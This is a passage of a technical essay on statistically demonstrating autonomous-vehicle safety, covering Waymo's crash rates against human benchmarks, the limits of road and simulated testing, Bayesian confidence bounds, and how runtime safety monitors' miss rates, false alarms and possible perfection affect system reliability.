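Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) both concluded that testing cannot confirm such a target for software before it enters service. Littlewood and Strigini added a rule of thumb that an observer who knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without a failure should give it about a 50% chance of running another *t* hours without one. Butler and Finelli argued that redundant software doesn't avoid the problem, because engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently, which takes just as much testing.

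Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, that is about 14 million hours, less than half a per cent of the hours the aviation target requires.

### What Waymo's miles show

On a public website, Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. The table gives Waymo's rates per million miles. The counts are calculated from the published differences, and the intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses.

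| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | 95% interval | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.23–0.37 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002–0.03 | 0.21 | −95% |

Three serious crashes is a small number for estimating a rate, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even at the upper end of the interval, Waymo's rate is about 85% below the human rate.

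The comparison depends on how Waymo calculates the human rate. It uses police records from the counties where its cars operate and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary by place. The human rate for injury crashes, for example, is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes when it calculates this rate. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

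Waymo has to report every crash that causes an injury, but human drivers don't report about 32% of theirs to the police, so the company raises the human injury rate to correct for this. That correction is uncertain and may differ between cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers.

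The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, divided crashes into eleven types, using data from 56.7 million miles. In the latest figures, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, nearly half of Waymo's total, where human drivers would have had 169. Waymo's total includes any injury crashes in which someone drove into a Waymo car that had braked or stopped needlessly, so it already counts some of the harm from false alarms. It doesn't include harm without a collision, such as when stalled cars delayed an ambulance during the December 2025 outage.

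Outside researchers mostly accept the direction of the result but question how far it extends. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* warns that a direct comparison is impossible without laborious corrections for the different reporting rules. It adds that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts point out that the cars are restricted to pre-mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare.

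The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for all human-driven vehicles, and 90% fewer than for recent models alone. There is no similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

### Fatal crashes and single cities

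Waymo has driven enough miles to show a large reduction in injuries, airbag deployments and serious crashes on city streets, but too few to show whether deaths have fallen. It does not publish a separate fatal-crash rate and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Even if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound on the fatal-crash rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The bound would be 1.7 with one fatal crash and 2.9 with three. The comparison is rough because the national figure counts deaths on all roads, while Waymo counts vehicles in crashes on city streets.

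Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, so it added roughly 50 million in the next three months. At that rate, it would pass 435 million miles, the number required with one death, in the spring of 2027.

The data for single cities are thinner. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for three of them, but the strength of the evidence differs greatly:

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's | Chance of none at the human rate |
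|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

A fleet no safer than human drivers could easily have had the same record in Atlanta. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of an earlier comparison because its cars had driven too few miles there.

### Evidence from an older version

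The 3/*n* rule assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same throughout the test. Learned controllers change often, and a new version may fail where the old one didn't. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires testing the software version that the reliability claim covers, and some road testing for every new version.

Waymo's published rates combine all versions. The company argues that dividing the data would leave too few crashes for a comparison, and that researchers routinely group different versions of a safety technology. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, but it can hide a bad update. If a new release tripled the rate of injury crashes over the most recent 10 million miles, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72, well within the present interval. A separate count for the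 release would show the increase, with about 20 injury crashes instead of 7. Even a separate count would probably not reveal a tripled rate of serious crashes, which would mean only 0.3 crashes in 10 million miles.

A new release can still pass a basic test fairly quickly. If it drives 14 million miles without a serious crash, the 3/*n* rule puts its serious-crash rate below the human rate. The whole fleet drives about four million miles a week, so this would take less than a month. The same test for deaths would take well over a year, and the company will probably have replaced the release by then.

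Driving conditions also vary, but Waymo's present cities have no appreciable snow, and its comparison adjusts for place but not for time of day. The Poisson intervals treat crashes as independent, though a power cut or a faulty map update could affect hundreds of cars at once. Ten crashes with one cause provide less information about the ordinary crash rate than ten unrelated ones, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

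### Simulated miles

Simulation can supply far more miles than roads can, but it needs to reproduce how often each situation occurs. If situation *i* comes up *w*ᵢ times per mile and the car fails in a fraction *f*ᵢ of those cases, the overall failure rate is

$$\lambda=\sum_i w_i f_i$$

Simulation estimates the *f*ᵢ, but the *w*ᵢ have to come from real-world data. Suppose a simulated car fails once in every 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. If such encounters happen once every 100,000 miles, they cause one failure per 100 million miles. If they really happen once every 10,000 miles, the failure rate is ten times higher, and simulating more encounters will not reveal the mistake. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) addresses this kind of testing, in which engineers choose situations instead of logging miles.

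A simulation also leaves out situations that nobody thought to include. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about fatal crashes between human drivers, but a collection of such crashes would not include a car that drags a pedestrian because it has misread a collision.

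### Adding what engineers already know

The 3/*n* rule uses only the miles driven, but companies also have reasons to think a car is safe before they put it on the road. A Bayesian calculation can include those reasons by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates. When failure rates are very low, there is almost no data to check the prior against, so its assumed shape can determine the result.

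*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which lets engineers state a limited belief rather than a full prior. For example, they might say they are 90% confident of meeting a design goal. The method considers every prior that fits this belief and reports the least favourable result.

Let θ be the engineers' confidence, before any driving, that the failure rate is at most ε. They want to show that it is at most *p*, which is higher than ε. The least favourable prior places the probability θ exactly at ε, where a failure-free record supports it least. It places the rest just above *p*, where the car would be unacceptable but as hard as possible to expose. After *n* failure-free miles, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is therefore at least

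$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

Setting this to 95% gives the miles needed:

$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

Take *p* as the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε as a tenth of it.

| Confidence in the design goal before driving | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
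| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

If the engineers start out 90% confident that the car is good, the requirement drops to little more than a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. At 95%, they already believe what they want to show, so no driving is needed to reach that level. At 50%, the method requires more miles than the 3/*n* rule. The rule limits how likely a bad car is to pass, whereas the Bayesian result gives the probability that this car is good.

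A single death greatly increases the number of miles needed. The least favourable prior could place the favourable probability at a failure rate of zero, which a death rules out, so the engineers also have to state the lowest rate they consider possible. If that is a hundredth of the human rate, an engineer who started at 90% confidence needs about 500 million miles after one death, compared with 76 million after none.

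The initial confidence has to come from a source such as design analysis, simulation or an earlier version's record. If it comes from an unrepresentative simulation, the error carries through to the final figure. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by one of the researchers behind the method, similarly argues that strong claims remain hard to prove and complains of safety claims based on "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

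### What a monitor changes

The failure rates so far have been for the whole system. Waymo's crash rates, for example, cover the learned controller together with its fallbacks and remote staff. Researchers can measure how often the controller alone needs help by counting the times a human test driver takes over. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, analysed such takeovers from 51 months of Waymo's road tests, looking for a trend as the software changed. A takeover doesn't necessarily mean the car would have crashed.

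Testing a controller separately from its monitor appears to be much easier than testing them together. Suppose the target is at most one accident per 100 million miles. Without a monitor, the 3/*n* rule requires 300 million failure-free miles. If a monitor misses one failure in 100, the controller can fail once per million miles and still meet the target, and 3 million failure-free miles are enough to show that it fails no more often than that.

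But the miss rate also needs evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most one failure in 100, it must catch 300 failures in a row. A controller that fails once in a million miles takes 300 million miles to produce them, so the saving disappears. The same happens with any other division of the target. If the controller fails λ times per mile and the monitor misses a fraction *m*, measuring the miss rate on the road takes

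$$\frac{3}{m}\times\frac{1}{\lambda}=\frac{3}{m\lambda}$$

miles, which is 3 divided by the target for the whole system. A monitor therefore saves road testing only if engineers can get realistic failures from another source, such as simulation, deliberately injected faults or earlier versions of the controller. Two separate 95% bounds also guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold.

The simple product omits two other ways in which a monitored system can fail. The fallback may not prevent the accident even after a timely alarm, which happens with probability *u*, and a false alarm may itself cause an accident. With *a* false alarms per mile and a probability *h* that each does harm, the accident rate is

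$$\lambda_{system}=\lambda\,[\,m+(1-m)u\,]+a\,h$$

If the fallback fails once in 100 interventions, the accident rate doubles to about two per 100 million miles. If the monitor also raises a false alarm every 1,000 miles, and one in 100,000 false alarms causes an accident, that adds one more accident per 100 million miles. The system then has three times as many accidents as the target allows, even though the controller and monitor each meet their own targets.

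Late alarms also count as misses. If a monitor fails to detect 1% of failures and exceeds the time budget in 2% of the rest, its effective miss rate is about 3%. *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops*, a 2026 journal article by Kaczmarek, treats these errors together. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) describes the article's model as a monitor with a measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of detection delays. Kaczmarek uses these measurements to derive an upper bound on the probability of failure over a limited period.

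### When the miss rate changes

A monitor's measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of failure it was measured on. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls it "illusory" to solve the testing problem by multiplying a fixed miss rate by the controller's failure rate. As a controller learns, it may stop making the mistakes that the monitor catches easily and keep making those that the monitor misses.

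Suppose, for example, that over 100 million miles a controller fails 90 times with a stationary obstacle ahead, and the monitor catches all 90 failures. The controller also fails 10 times when a pedestrian steps out suddenly, and the monitor misses one of those.

| | Stationary obstacle | Sudden pedestrian | All failures | Monitor's miss rate | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1% | 1 |
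| After retraining | 10 | 15 | 25 | 6% | 1.5 |

Retraining makes the controller four times safer without the monitor, but the monitored car has 50% more accidents. An engineer who still assumed a 1% miss rate would expect only 0.25 accidents.

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated car. They saved its neural network at several stages of training and let each version drive the same routes without a monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed each crash with a lidar-based monitor that could brake during the last two seconds. Because the replay repeated the controller's original commands, they could count how many crashes the monitor prevented for each version. Further training sometimes made the monitor less effective, and in some cases made the controller safer but the whole car less safe.

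The car was primitive and its network only partly trained, so the study shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is in commercial vehicles. The researchers also ignored crashes caused by false alarms. These crashes could make the effect worse if a better controller learned aggressive manoeuvres that caused the monitor to brake unnecessarily. Engineers can guard against the effect by retesting the monitor with each new version of the controller and recording its miss rate separately for each kind of failure.

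A monitor's past miss rate doesn't predict how often it will fail under attack, because the attacker chooses when the errors occur. Al-Eryani studies learned controllers in mobile phone networks, where the monitor relies partly on measurements from users' phones. An attacker who controls enough of those measurements can make a safe and an unsafe situation look identical. Any monitor that reads only those measurements must then either interrupt the safe operation or miss the unsafe one. The remedy is to give the monitor measurements that the attacker cannot influence. In Al-Eryani's example network, adding three such measurements raised the number of corrupted measurements the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

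### A monitor that may be perfect

If a monitor is simple enough, engineers may be able to argue that it has no faults, in which case they would not need to measure its miss rate. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses systems with two channels. Channel A is complex and presumably has faults. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in use. In the basic case, either channel can bring the system to a safe state by itself.

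Engineers can't simply multiply two ordinary failure rates, because both channels may fail in the same situations, as recognition models do. Perfection is different because it does not vary from one situation to the next. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails every time A does. The probability that the system fails in a given situation is therefore at most

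$$P(\text{A fails})\times P(\text{B is not perfect})$$

If the learned controller fails once in a million miles and engineers are 99% sure that the monitor is perfect, the bound is one accident in 100 million miles. A monitor with a 1% miss rate gives the same figure, but its accidents are spread over all the cars and years. With the possibly perfect monitor, there is a 99% chance that no failure gets through and a 1% chance that every car has a flawed monitor, in which case the fleet could have an accident every million miles.

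The multiplication also requires that doubts about the two channels be unrelated. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this problem in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers have misunderstood how the car behaves on wet roads. If they have, the controller fails once in 100,000 miles and the monitor has a 10% chance of being flawed. If they haven't, both are faultless. On average, the controller then fails once in a million miles and the monitor has a 1% chance of being flawed, as before. But the bound is now one accident in 10 million miles, ten times the rate obtained by multiplying the averages, because the same misunderstanding affects both channels.

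A claim of perfection has to cover the whole channel, including its sensors and its model of the machine. Errors in either can invalidate the claim, as they can a Simplex guarantee. The argument is therefore most convincing for limits the machine can measure directly, such as the speed of a robot arm or the angle of a joint. It is much weaker for a monitor that has to recognise pedestrians, because its perception can fail in ways nobody can rule out by analysis.
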